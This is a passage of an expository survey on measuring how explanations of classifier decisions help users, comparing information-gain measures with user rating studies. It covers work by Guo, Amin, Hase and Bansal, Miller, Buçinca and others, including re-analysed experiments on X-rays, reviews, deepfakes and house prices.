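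*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) generalizes this point. It replaces the ideal user with a limited family of prediction rules and measures how much the best rule in the family can reduce the average surprise at the truth by using the input. If the family is unlimited, the measure equals ordinary mutual information. Processing an input can create usable information when the family is limited, as when someone decrypts an intercepted message. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead describes processing as making existing information more usable, not as creating new information. Both descriptions fit the red mark. The measure cannot be negative because the family must include rules that ignore the input, but a real user may be unable to ignore a misleading heat map.

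The log score turns this reply into an equation. A user's average surprise at the truth equals the ideal user's average surprise plus the average KL divergence of the user's belief from the ideal one. By Proposition 1, the explanation leaves the ideal user's surprise unchanged. If D₀ is the user's average divergence before the explanation and D₁ is the divergence after it, then

average information gain = D₀ − D₁.

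The gain is therefore how much closer the explanation brought the user's belief to the one they could already have held. An ideal user starts with D₀ = 0, so an explanation can only leave their belief unchanged or make it worse.

Guo and colleagues describe several ways an explanation might help imperfect users. A radiologist who misreads faint shadows could benefit if the explanation is easier to interpret than the X-ray. A hurried radiologist who reads the X-ray well but chooses carelessly could benefit by checking whether the highlighted areas are the ones they would have relied on, and accepting the prediction more readily if so. Someone who knows nothing about X-rays can't make that check, and could benefit only if the explanation directly included the probability that the prediction was right.

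### Three values of an explanation

Since the benefit depends on what users fail to extract, Guo and colleagues measure it in three stages.

| Value | Definition | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(no information) | Cases with known outcomes |
| Human-complementary | R(A, X) − R(A) | The same cases, with the decisions A that people made without the explanation |
| Behavioral | Users' average score with the explanation minus their average score without it | An experiment that gives the explanation to some users and withholds it from others |

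The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by using the input instead of always taking the single best action. It doesn't depend on the explanation, so researchers can calculate it before designing one. If it is small, even a perfect explanation could help only a little.

The human-complementary value measures how much of that potential people's own decisions leave unused. It relies on the assumption that any information people use will show up in what they decide. An ideal user reads those decisions and corrects for any consistent mistakes, so people who always chose the wrong action would count as having all the information. A low value therefore doesn't prove that people are performing well.

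The behavioral value is the effect of the explanation on how well actual users perform. It is negative when the explanation makes them perform worse. It can exceed the theoretic value if users without the explanation perform worse than they would by always taking the best single action.

Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 decisions, and users score a point for accepting a right decision or rejecting a wrong one. Accepting every decision scores 80 points, and an ideal user who studies the inputs scores 95. Real users score 84 without the explanation and 86 with it. The theoretic value is 15 points (95 − 80). If users know nothing that isn't in the input, the human-complementary value is 11 points (95 − 84), because an ideal user who saw only their unaided choices could do no better than copy them. The behavioral value is 2 points (86 − 84), so users with the explanation still miss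 9 of the 11 available points.

To find out why those points were lost, researchers can calculate R(A, Z), the best score possible from people's earlier choices and the explanation alone. If it is 85, the explanation contains little information that people lacked, and a different kind of explanation might be needed. If it is 93, the explanation already contains most of the missing information, so clearer presentation or training would be a better remedy.

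The ideal score is hard to estimate for photographs and text. Because no two photographs are identical, a naive calculation would treat each one as perfectly predicting its own outcome. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs into clusters, estimating the probability of each state within a cluster from one part of the data, and testing the estimates on the rest. They try different numbers of clusters, up to 100, and keep the best-performing clustering whose scores on the two parts are close.

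Clustering discards information, so the estimated ceiling may be too low, and a user who sees the original photograph could in principle exceed it. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend showing participants the clustered version in any experiment that uses the ceiling, although this would make the task less like normal use of a classifier.

### What the re-analyses found

Guo and colleagues applied their method to chest X-rays and records from a Boston hospital. The state was whether a patient had heart dysfunction, as judged by blood tests, and the action was whether to perform an invasive procedure. Performing the procedure scored 1 if the patient had heart dysfunction and 0 if not, while doing nothing scored 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the score from the best single action, so an explanation could help.

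The researchers compared four kinds of explanation. Two showed a similar case from the data, one with the same predicted label and one with a different label. The others were LIME and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over combinations of the rest. The similar cases were more informative on their own than LIME or SHAP, but all four were far below 0.12. The explanations alone added little to the doctors' judgments, which the researchers inferred from written radiology reports.

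The other two datasets came from experiments in which people classified reviews with a classifier's help. In one, people judged whether a review was positive or negative, and the explanations highlighted words chosen by experts or by software. Most of these explanations contained almost no information that people's own judgments lacked. In the other, people judged whether a review was genuine or deceptive, and the explanations alone could supply between 26% and 39% of the potential improvement. The original data didn't include the explanations that participants had seen, so the researchers rebuilt them from the published instructions.

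These results show that most of the possible benefit would have to come from helping people read the input better. A highlighted word might do this by drawing attention to the sentence around it, even if the word adds nothing by itself. The estimates of what explanations contain can't show whether that happens, so measuring the behavioral value requires an experiment.

An earlier version of the paper included a check on house prices in Ames, Iowa. The researchers simulated people's guesses with a simple formula based on three features. Knowing the features reduced an ideal user's percentage error by 24.2% compared with knowing only the general distribution of prices, but by only 9% compared with knowing the simulated guesses. SHAP explanations added some information to the classifier's prediction but none to the features, as Proposition 1 requires.

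### Information that changes no action

The scores in these re-analyses are not in bits. An explanation can add bits of information and still have no value in a decision problem, where information has value only if it could change what someone does.

The explanation in the earlier example looks sensible for 90% of correct decisions and 30% of wrong ones. It raises an ideal user's belief that the decision is correct from 80% to 92.3% if it looks sensible, and lowers it to 36.4% if it doesn't. On average, it adds 0.209 bits of information. Suppose the user accepts a decision only if their belief exceeds a threshold q. The scoring rule that matches this threshold gives 1 − q for accepting a correct decision, −q for accepting a wrong one, and 0 for rejecting a decision.

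| Threshold q | Without the explanation | With the explanation | Value per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Accept | Always accept | 0 |
| 50% | Accept | Reject if it looks odd | 0.030 |
| 75% | Accept | Reject if it looks odd | 0.085 |
| 90% | Reject | Accept if it looks sensible | 0.018 |
| 95% | Reject | Always reject | 0 |

With a threshold of 30% or 95%, the explanation still moves the user's belief by the same amount, but never across the threshold. Summing the values over all thresholds, using the log score's weights, gives the 0.209 bits.

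Bits are also a decision value, for a problem in which the action is to state a belief and the log score is the payoff. A signal V lowers an ideal user's average surprise from H(S), the entropy of the state S, to the remaining entropy H(S | V). The value of the signal is

H(S) − H(S | V) = I(S; V),

the mutual information between the signal and the state. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give this result for a state with two possibilities, and *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) obtains it for the value of predicting one variable from another. For real users, the behavioral value under the log score is the average information gain over users shown no explanation. Every change of belief counts in this problem, because the belief is the action.

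Participants got one point for a right answer on the review datasets, which corresponds to a single threshold of 50%. The near-zero result for positive and negative reviews therefore doesn't rule out some information gain. For example, an explanation that moved an 80% belief to 90% half the time and to 70% otherwise, with both beliefs well calibrated, would add 0.047 bits but never change an answer. For an ideal user, a signal that adds zero bits can't improve any decision, because it is unrelated to the state.

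When researchers don't know the threshold, they can test every threshold. A signal that is at least as valuable as another at every threshold is at least as valuable in any decision problem with the same two states. Guo, Wu and colleagues compared five image classifiers for chest X-rays this way, at thresholds one percentage point apart. VisionTransformer was the most valuable at every threshold. In many pairs of signals, neither will be better at every threshold, and the choice between them then depends on how much each kind of error matters to the user.

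### Redundant and double-counted information

How much a signal adds also depends on what the user already knows. Amin and colleagues define the marginal value of an AI system's recommendation as the value of the recommendation combined with the person's own information, minus the value of that information alone. If the system only summarizes an X-ray that an expert has already read, the marginal value is close to zero, however accurate the system is. The definition also applies to explanations.

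A signal's marginal value can also be higher than its value alone. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. One positive flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires a probability of 50%, only both flags together can change whether a patient is treated.

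The first flag provides 0.0037 bits on average and the second slightly less, 0.0030. The benefit of combining them comes entirely from the treatment threshold. The two tick boxes, by contrast, are worth more together even when measured in bits.

Amin and colleagues also prove that, under the log score or squared error, the realized benefit of a recommendation equals its marginal value minus a penalty for misuse. The penalty is the average distance between the person's conclusion and an ideal user's. The baseline is a person who already uses their own information perfectly. The equation D₀ − D₁ covers the opposite case, in which the marginal value is zero but the person had room to improve.

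A common misuse is correlation neglect, treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. Suppose a user notices that the animal's ears look right for a husky, which correctly raises their belief in the label from 80% to 92.3%. A heat map then highlights the ears. If the heat map adds nothing to what the user already saw, their belief should stay at 92.3%. A user who counts the ears again as fresh evidence of the same strength will reach 97.3%, and will lose an average of 0.046 bits on such decisions.

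Amin and colleagues model this with a pool of clues, some available to the person and some to the AI system. The overlap is the share of the system's clues that the person already has. If the overlap is below one half, even a weak system helps a person who ignores the overlap. Above one half, a weak system harms them, and the more the overlap grows, the stronger a system must be to help. When the overlap is complete, the system always harms them.

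The model concerns numerical estimates and recommendations, so its threshold of one half may not hold for explanations. But the danger is probably greater for explanations, because they come from an input the user is often already looking at. An explanation that repeats what the user has noticed would raise their confidence without improving their judgment.

Guo, Wu and colleagues estimate the marginal value of a new signal from data by comparing how well an ideal user could do with people's decisions alone and with both the decisions and the signal. They re-analysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI system's prediction. By the Brier score, people's first judgments held about 15% of the available information and the system's predictions about 65%. The judgments people made after seeing the predictions held only 30%. People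 were discarding useful information, since repeating the system's prediction would have kept all 65%.

Their re-analysis of four other tasks, which included identifying art styles and detecting sarcasm, found a similar gap. After people saw the AI system's confidence, their squared error fell by 12% to 37% of the possible improvement from adding its advice to their first answers. People improved more on a task about cities, where the possible improvement was smallest, than on one about census data, where it was larger. The available information was therefore only a rough guide to how much people would use.

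Amin and colleagues suggest designing interfaces that separate new information from redundant information. Guo, Wu and colleagues tested an explanation of this kind with 421 people, who estimated house prices first alone and then with an AI system's prediction. Their method, ILIV-SHAP, uses earlier participants' estimates to find where the prediction contains information that people tend to miss, and highlights the features responsible. The study used two AI systems that were about equally accurate. One used all six features of each house, including two that the researchers had disguised so participants couldn't interpret them. The other used only the four features that participants could understand.

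| Reduction in average percentage error | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System using all six features | 5.96 points | 5.88 points | 6.94 points |
| System using four features | 6.33 points | 6.22 points | 5.31 points |

With the system that had information participants lacked, participants improved more with the highlights than with plain SHAP or no explanation, and both differences were statistically significant. Plain SHAP made almost no difference with either system. With the system that had little to add, participants who saw the highlights improved about one point less than those who saw no explanation. The study doesn't establish why, but participants may have double-counted information, since the highlights indicated that the system had significant information beyond their own. The experiment scored price estimates rather than beliefs, so it can't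 show whether participants became better at judging when the system was right.

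## Rating studies: what users say about explanations

The simplest way to find out whether an explanation helped someone is to ask them. In a typical rating study, participants look at a classifier's decisions and their explanations, then rate their agreement with statements such as "the explanation is satisfying" on a five- or seven-point scale. Researchers compare the average ratings for different kinds of explanation. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) observes that most studies of trust in explained models use such scales and count a higher score as a success. These ratings can't be converted into information gain because participants never state the probability that a decision is correct.

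### Satisfaction and trust scales

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) presents the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a widely used questionnaire. The paper defines satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. It separates this from the "goodness" of an explanation, which independent judges assess with a checklist, outside any particular use.

*Features of Explainability* (2022) reproduces a version of the scale about an app. Six of its eight statements concern qualities such as completeness, detail and usefulness. The other two come close to describing belief in the decision: that the explanation "shows me how accurate the app is", and that it "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the app". Users who agree with the last statement are claiming that the explanation made them better at telling correct decisions from wrong ones. But users misled by an explanation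 may agree as readily as users helped by it, and only a test that includes both correct and wrong decisions could distinguish the two groups.

Users also rate their trust in the app on a companion scale, including whether they "can count on it to be correct all the time". Someone who has learned that a classifier is right 80% of the time should disagree. An explanation that taught users the classifier's true accuracy could therefore lower the trust score.

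Researchers check these questionnaires mainly for consistency. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used the satisfaction scale alongside a German trust questionnaire with separate items for trust and distrust. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the answers to a set of items agree, was 0.73 for trust and 0.68 for distrust. These values suggest that the items measure something in common, but they don't show that the trust was deserved.

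The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.6, so people who trusted more tended to distrust less, but the relationship was far from perfect. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski et al., 2024) found a similar separation when 1,485 people rated trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems on the most commonly used trust questionnaire. Its designers meant it to measure one quality, but the answers fitted two, trust and distrust. Belief in a decision can't split this way, because a user who is 70% sure that the decision is right must be 30% sure that it is wrong. No simple formula can therefore convert a trust score into a probability.

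### Ratings and performance

Hase and Bansal collected ratings and test results from the same people. They tested 32 undergraduates on two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for income records, and gathered 2,166 responses. Participants had to predict the classifier's output, so the tests measured simulatability rather than belief in the decision. They also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the classifier made its prediction.

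The ratings did not reliably indicate who would predict correctly. A rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on income records (95% confidence intervals). Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they have not ruled out a link, and a gain of five points per step would make ratings quite useful.

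Participants gave similar ratings to two explanations of the income classifier that had different estimated effects on their accuracy. On average, they rated LIME 5.36 and a display that combined LIME with three other methods 5.10. LIME raised their accuracy by an estimated 11.3 points and the combined display by 0.3, each with a margin of error of about nine or ten points.

Hase and Bansal told participants to rate how well an explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, regardless of whether the prediction was correct. This instruction makes sense for a study of understanding, but it means the ratings leave out what information gain measures.

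In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked whether ratings could reveal when an explanation has no useful content. They had 189 people practise choosing the best age at which to claim an American state pension, and then tested them without help. During practice, one group received informative explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group received placebo explanations, for example that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits for this person, and a third group received none.

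In the test, the informative group's choices were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The informative group did significantly better than the placebo group. It also earned significantly larger bonuses than the group without explanations, but its errors were not significantly smaller. Yet the informative and placebo groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that had explained the answers, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

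That result is less surprising given what participants were asked. Two of the three satisfaction statements were about enjoying the agent or working with it. Three other statements were about whether its explanations had helped, and there the comparison was inconclusive, since the two groups were neither clearly different nor clearly equal. People may be able to recognise a placebo explanation if researchers ask the right question.

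Participants who made smaller errors rated the explanations as more helpful, with a correlation of −0.32 between error and rating. Shymanski and colleagues take this to mean that doing well made people feel better about the explanations. The procedure supports this interpretation, since participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test and rated the explanations afterwards. Ratings collected before the test would have been better evidence of whether people knew how much they had learned. The task taught a skill and involved no classifier, so it can't show how a placebo explanation affects belief in a decision.

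### Feeling that one understands

A user can sincerely report that an explanation is easy to understand and still misread it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested 200 people on four kinds of explanation for classifiers that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. For each explanation, participants marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer", one that the explanation settled and one that it left open. The classifiers were simple enough for every explanation to be exactly faithful, so inaccurate explanations could not have caused participants' mistakes.

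One explanation was a bar chart of how much the classifier relied on each health measurement overall. The chart didn't show whether a high value raised or lowered the predicted risk, but more than 60% of participants gave a definite answer to a statement that depended on this.

Participants found it easy to understand the bar chart and a map of how two measurements together affected the prediction. They found it harder to understand a counterfactual explanation and a display of the whole model. These ratings matched their understanding of what the explanations contained. They correctly judged 68% of the statements that the explanation settled for the bar chart and 85% for the map, against 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the whole model. But they were best at recognising what an explanation left open when they saw the counterfactual, and even then only 39% did so.

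Xuan and colleagues had each participant judge eight statements. "Cannot infer" was the right answer for four of them, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average. With the bar chart and the whole model, those who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". The study measured confidence in these answers, not belief in the classifier's decision. Still, a user who infers more from an explanation than it supports may change their belief without evidence.

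Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, found a similar gap with software agents trained to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. They asked 100 people to use an explanation to identify which of four goals an agent was pursuing. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Explanation | Goals identified correctly | Rated understanding (1–5) | Rated ease (1–5) |
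|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar position | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Description of the agent's next move | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 |

Participants rated their understanding almost equally with the video and with the description of the next move, but they were nearly twice as accurate with the video. Their confidence in individual answers was also a better guide to accuracy with the video. When they felt very confident, they were right 60% of the time with the video but only 21% with the description.

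### Reported trust and reliance

The second experiment by Buçinca and colleagues came closer to a user's normal situation. In it, 102 people decided for themselves whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. Most of them received recommendations from a simulated AI system, which was right on 75% of the plates, and 65 also saw explanations. The explanation was a list of ingredients the system had recognised in one half of the session, and four photographs of similar plates in the other half.

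| | Ingredient list | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Share of participants who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Correct answers when the system was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the system was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Participants trusted the system more with the ingredient list, but they also over-relied on it more, accepting 52% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 37% with the similar plates. By a rough estimate from these averages, the mutual information between accepting a recommendation and the recommendation being correct is 0.055 bits with the ingredient list and 0.099 bits with the similar plates. This isn't an information gain, since nobody stated a probability, but it suggests that participants preferred the explanation that left them only about half as good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

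The ratings also depended on the task. When Buçinca and colleagues had 183 other people predict the system's decision, 62% preferred the similar plates. Both experiments produced the same main results when repeated. The researchers suspect that the ingredient lists took more effort to check, and that people who were free to skip checking them accepted the recommendation.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, found that users' reported trust and their reliance on a classifier could move in opposite directions. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's decisions. The classifiers were 97%, 76% or 3% accurate, and the researchers highlighted either the words that had driven the decision, random words or no words. Of 327 participants, 286 gave valid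 responses.

With the 97% classifier, participants who saw faithful highlights reported less trust than those who saw none, but were misled more often. Reported trust averaged 2.7 with either kind of highlight and 3.0 without. Participants switched from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one in 36% of the possible cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none.

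This finding rests on few cases, because the 97% classifier made at most about one mistake that each participant could follow, and each condition had only about 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the results of this measure ambiguous and highly variable. With the 76% classifier, which made three or four mistakes per set of tweets, the figures were 12%, 13% and 11%, so the highlights made little difference.

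Another problem with trust scores is that they put the 3% classifier at the bottom, even though users could have learned as much from its decisions as from the best classifier's. It always gave the opposite label to the 97% classifier, so a participant who noticed this could have reversed its decisions and been right 97% of the time. A justified belief of 3% has the same entropy as one of 97%, about 0.19 bits. Participants rightly reported little trust in the 3% classifier, but they also rated it as much less predictable than the 97% one, although both were equally predictable.

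### Miller's requirements

Miller argues that higher trust is meaningless unless researchers know whether the model deserved it. If users think too highly of a poor model, a good explanation should lower their trust. The aim is therefore warranted trust and warranted distrust, each caused by how trustworthy the model is. Miller also distinguishes perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which they show by relying on the model.

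An experiment on demonstrated trust has to meet four requirements. Participants must do a task with measurable performance. They must knowingly risk something if they trust or distrust the model wrongly. They must have a real choice whether to rely on it. Finally, the researchers must vary the model's trustworthiness, for example by adding random errors to its answers, and measure trust at each level. In one design that Miller recommends, participants study a better and a worse model with explanations, then choose between them for each new task without seeing either model's answer. If the explanations work, participants should choose the better model more often.

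Experimenters can create only small risks for participants. Miller accepts bonus payments or points in a game as stakes, but warns against applying the results to high-stakes decisions. The size of the risk may matter especially for placebo explanations. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which an empty reason persuaded people to agree to a request almost as well as a real one. When agreeing had larger consequences, people were more likely to comply if the reason was informative than if it was empty. Participants who rate an explanation with nothing at stake may likewise accept an empty one almost as readily as a real one.

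Papenmeier and colleagues met the requirement that most rating studies miss by varying the classifier's accuracy and recording what participants did as well as what they said. Buçinca and colleagues included right and wrong recommendations and a real choice, but paid every participant the same $5, so participants lost no money by accepting a wrong recommendation.

An experiment on information gain can satisfy most of Miller's conditions by mixing correct and wrong decisions and paying participants by their log score. The score measures performance, and the payment creates a risk. Stating a belief isn't the same as choosing to rely on a classifier, but Miller accepts that trust comes in degrees and that a probability might represent it better than a yes or no. Mixing correct and wrong decisions also gives more detail than comparing whole models, because it shows whether users can tell when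 a generally good classifier has made a mistake.

### Nothing to score a rating against

The main argument for preferring information gain to ratings is that it is based on users' beliefs, which can be right or wrong. If a user rates the husky heat map six out of seven, no fact about the animal could make that rating incorrect. A persuasive explanation of a wrong decision can therefore earn an excellent rating.

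Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. A researcher choosing explanations by trust scores alone would have picked the misleading ones.

Average ratings can favour a worse explanation even when nobody intends to mislead. If users approve of an explanation whenever it looks sensible, the helpful explanation in the earlier example gets 78% approval, because it looks sensible in 78% of cases. An explanation that always looks sensible gets 100% approval but adds no information about whether a decision is correct. Of the 22 percentage points that the helpful explanation loses, 14 come from cases where it warned users about a wrong decision.

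Researchers could recover some of this information by comparing ratings for correct and wrong decisions, as Hase and Bansal did. On film reviews, explanations received an average rating of 4.44 for correct decisions and 4.12 for wrong ones. On income records, the averages were 5.09 and 4.64. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants had also seen the true categories, so the comparison can't show whether the explanations would have helped someone who hadn't seen them recognize wrong decisions.

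Ratings also lack a common scale, since one person's 5 may be another person's 3. Hase and Bansal therefore repeated their analysis after adjusting each rating for the participant's other ratings. By contrast, a stated belief of 70% means for everyone that about seven in ten such decisions should be correct.

Beliefs are self-reports too, and people can state them just as carelessly as they give satisfaction ratings. But researchers can detect carelessly stated beliefs by comparing them with outcomes, and can discourage carelessness by paying for accuracy, whereas they have no outcome to check a satisfaction rating against.

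### The case for collecting ratings

An explanation can help only the people who read it, and people are more likely to read one they like. Miller notes that perceived trust affects whether people adopt a system and rely on it, and would not want an explanation that increased reliance while users said they distrusted it. Suppose a dense chart provides 0.20 bits per decision to those who read it, but 70% of users skip it. A simpler chart provides 0.10 bits, and only 10% skip it. Averaged over all users, the dense chart provides 0.06 bits and the simple one 0.09. An experiment that made everyone read the charts would favour the dense one, but low ratings might be a sign that many users would skip it.

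This argument holds only if the explanation helps its readers, because a misleading explanation does more harm the more popular it is. Ratings from an artificial task may also predict use poorly, since the explanation participants preferred differed between Buçinca and colleagues' two experiments.

Ratings are also quick to collect. A participant can fill in an eight-item scale in a minute or two, while a single user would need to judge about 55 decisions to show a clear average gain from even the helpful explanation above. Researchers also don't need to know which decisions were correct to collect ratings. Miller points out that this information is often unavailable, or less certain than it looks.

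Low ratings can show designers what confuses people. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, participants gave lower ease ratings to the explanations they understood less well. The reward forecast that Towers and colleagues tested received the lowest ratings for understanding, even though it ranked second in accuracy. Most of its advantage over guessing came from one goal, losing a life, which participants could recognise because it was the only one with negative rewards. On the other three goals, they did little better than guessing. The low ratings reflected this difficulty, which the overall accuracy partly hid. The researchers suggest that the explanation required too much technical knowledge.

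Ratings can also reflect large differences between classifiers. Participants in the tweet experiment never reported more trust in a less accurate classifier than in a more accurate one, whatever highlights they saw. Experts may give more useful ratings than the general public, and Shymanski and colleagues limit their conclusions to people without expertise in the task or in machine learning.

Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings to complement measures of performance, not to replace them. With both, a designer can see that an explanation with a high information gain but poor ratings may need a clearer layout or shorter text. If users like an explanation that gives them no information gain, a more attractive presentation won't make it useful.

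## Experiments that record belief before and after an explanation

A rating records what someone thought of an explanation. To find out whether the explanation moved their belief toward the truth, researchers have to ask for that belief twice, about a decision they already know to be right or wrong. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Show the participant the input and the classifier's decision.
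2. Ask for the probability that the decision is correct.
3. Show the explanation.
4. Ask for the probability again.
5. Reveal whether the decision was correct, or hold this back.
6. Take the log score of both answers and subtract the first from the second.

In many experiments, participants give their first answer before they see the classifier's decision. The change in their belief then combines the effect of learning the decision with the effect of the explanation. To separate the two, researchers need either to ask again after showing the decision but before showing the explanation, or to include a group that sees only the decision.

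Step 5 involves a trade-off. Feedback after every item teaches participants how accurate the classifier is, so their beliefs may improve even if the explanations are useless. Without any feedback, they can't learn what the explanations indicate, for example that odd-looking heat maps tend to accompany mistakes. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (Shafti, Derks and colleagues, 2022) splits the session to address this. Participants saw the right answer after each of 30 practice trials, then did 30 test trials with only a running score as feedback.

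### Revealing the answer before the explanation

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students up to 16 puzzles each. Every puzzle was a grid of shapes with a missing panel, which the students had to choose from eight options. The students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing its explanation. Each time, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

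In half of the session, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and wrote reasons for them. In the other half, DCNet, an image network trained on such puzzles, supplied the answers, and a heat map showed which regions most affected the network's score when blacked out. The researchers told participants that the AI was about 76% accurate.

| Stage | Correct answers | Mean confidence (1–5) |
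|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer increased only participants' accuracy, and seeing the explanation increased only their confidence. Both increases were statistically significant.

The explanations didn't help participants notice the AI's mistakes either. The published percentages correspond to 98 trials on which the AI was wrong and 108 on which it was right. Participants answered 33 of the 98 correctly both before and after the explanation, while their correct answers on the other 108 fell from 70 to 67. The sample was small, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

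The AI was therefore right on 52% of these trials, compared with the advertised 76%, probably because the analysis covered puzzles on which the participant had initially disagreed with the AI. Someone who gave each of these answers a 76% chance of being right would have scored 0.19 bits worse per answer than someone who always said 50%.

Greater confidence without greater accuracy suggests that the explanations had little or no information gain, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this. Suppose a rating of 1 means 0% and a rating of 5 means 100%, with equal steps between, so that average confidence rose from about 65% to 70%. Suppose also that half of the answers were right and nobody changed an answer after the explanation. The gain would then depend on which answers people became surer of.

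| Confidence rose on | Belief in right answers | Belief in wrong answers | Average gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers equally | 65% → 70% | 65% → 70% | −0.058 |
| Right answers only | 65% → 75% | 65% → 65% | +0.103 |
| Wrong answers only | 65% → 65% | 65% → 75% | −0.243 |

All three rows have the same average confidence and the same accuracy. To choose between them, a researcher needs a probability before and after the explanation for every puzzle, and whether the answer was right. Cohen and colleagues published their participants' individual responses, so a researcher could check where confidence rose, but not what probability a participant meant by a rating of 4.

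Another obstacle is that participants rated confidence in their own answer, not in the AI's. The two are the same when a participant adopts the AI's answer. But when a participant keeps a different answer with 70% confidence, the remaining 30% is split among the other seven options, and the AI's answer could have anywhere from none to all of it. Belief in the AI's decision is therefore unknown on trials where participants chose a different answer.

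*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), a survey about software that predicts how a business process will turn out, also found that changes in confidence did not match changes in performance. Participants who saw rule-based explanations scored 2.27 out of 4 before the explanation and 2.23 after it, yet became more confident. Those who saw counterfactual explanations improved from 1.70 to 1.85 without becoming more confident. Scores varied widely between people, so neither change in performance is strong evidence by itself.

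### A choice between two labels

If there are only two labels, a person's confidence in their own answer also determines their belief in the classifier's. Someone who is 80% sure that a news item is true gives a 20% chance to the classifier's label "fake". *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, used a task of this kind.

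In the experiment, 70 people judged 25 short news items as true or fake and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, before and after seeing one of five displays. Yao chose the items so that the classifier was wrong on 10 of them. One display had no AI output, and another had only the classifier's label and score. The other three added coloured highlights on the words that, according to SHAP, pushed the classifier toward "true" or "fake". These highlights appeared all at once, three at a time, or three at a time with a warning that the classifier may fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events.

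| Display | Accuracy before → after | Change in confidence | Final Brier score | Switched to the AI's label when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.3% → 73.4% | +2.2 | 0.207 | – |
| Label and score | 74.9% → 70.6% | +5.1 | 0.245 | 32.1% |
| All highlights at once | 75.4% → 70.0% | +8.1 | 0.232 | 32.9% |
| Highlights in steps | 74.0% → 73.1% | +10.3 | 0.215 | 22.1% |
| Steps with a warning | 73.4% → 71.7% | +4.6 | 0.208 | 27.1% |

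Participants gave their first answers before seeing the classifier's label, so the change in their answers includes the label's effect. The effect of the highlights is the change with highlights minus the change with the label alone. Showing all the highlights at once barely changed how often people switched to a wrong label, but confidence rose by three points more than with the label alone.

Revealing the highlights in steps may make people less likely to adopt wrong advice. When the classifier erred, people switched to a wrong label on 22.1% of trials with the steps and 32.9% with the static display, where the highlights appeared together. But using a statistical model, Yao estimated that the odds of adopting wrong advice with the steps were between 0.40 and 1.27 times those with the static display, so there may be no real difference. People also spent a median of 7.8 seconds on the page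 with the steps, compared with 4.0 with the static display, and the extra time could explain any benefit.

With two labels, the squared error of a person's belief is the same whether the belief concerns their own answer or the classifier's, so Yao's Brier scores also apply to belief in the decision, though they aren't in bits. All three displays with highlights scored better than the label alone, but none scored better than the display with no AI. Participants were right about 74% of the time by themselves and the classifier only 60%, so they had little to learn from it. The study can't show whether the highlights would help people who are less accurate than the classifier.

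Yao also published the data, so anyone could move answers of 0 and 100 to slightly less extreme values, compute log scores, and subtract the label-only average.

### How far people moved

Shafti and colleagues measured belief shift directly in 167 people who predicted Portuguese pupils' final grades from facts such as absences and parents' jobs. Participants made an initial prediction, saw an AI system's prediction with or without a LIME explanation, and then made a final prediction. The researchers called the distance between the participant's two predictions the response shift and used it to measure trust in the AI.

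How far a participant's prediction moves doesn't show whether it got closer to the truth. Suppose a participant predicts a grade of 10, the AI predicts 14, and the pupil gets 12. Moving two points toward the AI's prediction would remove the participant's error, but moving four would leave the error as large as before.

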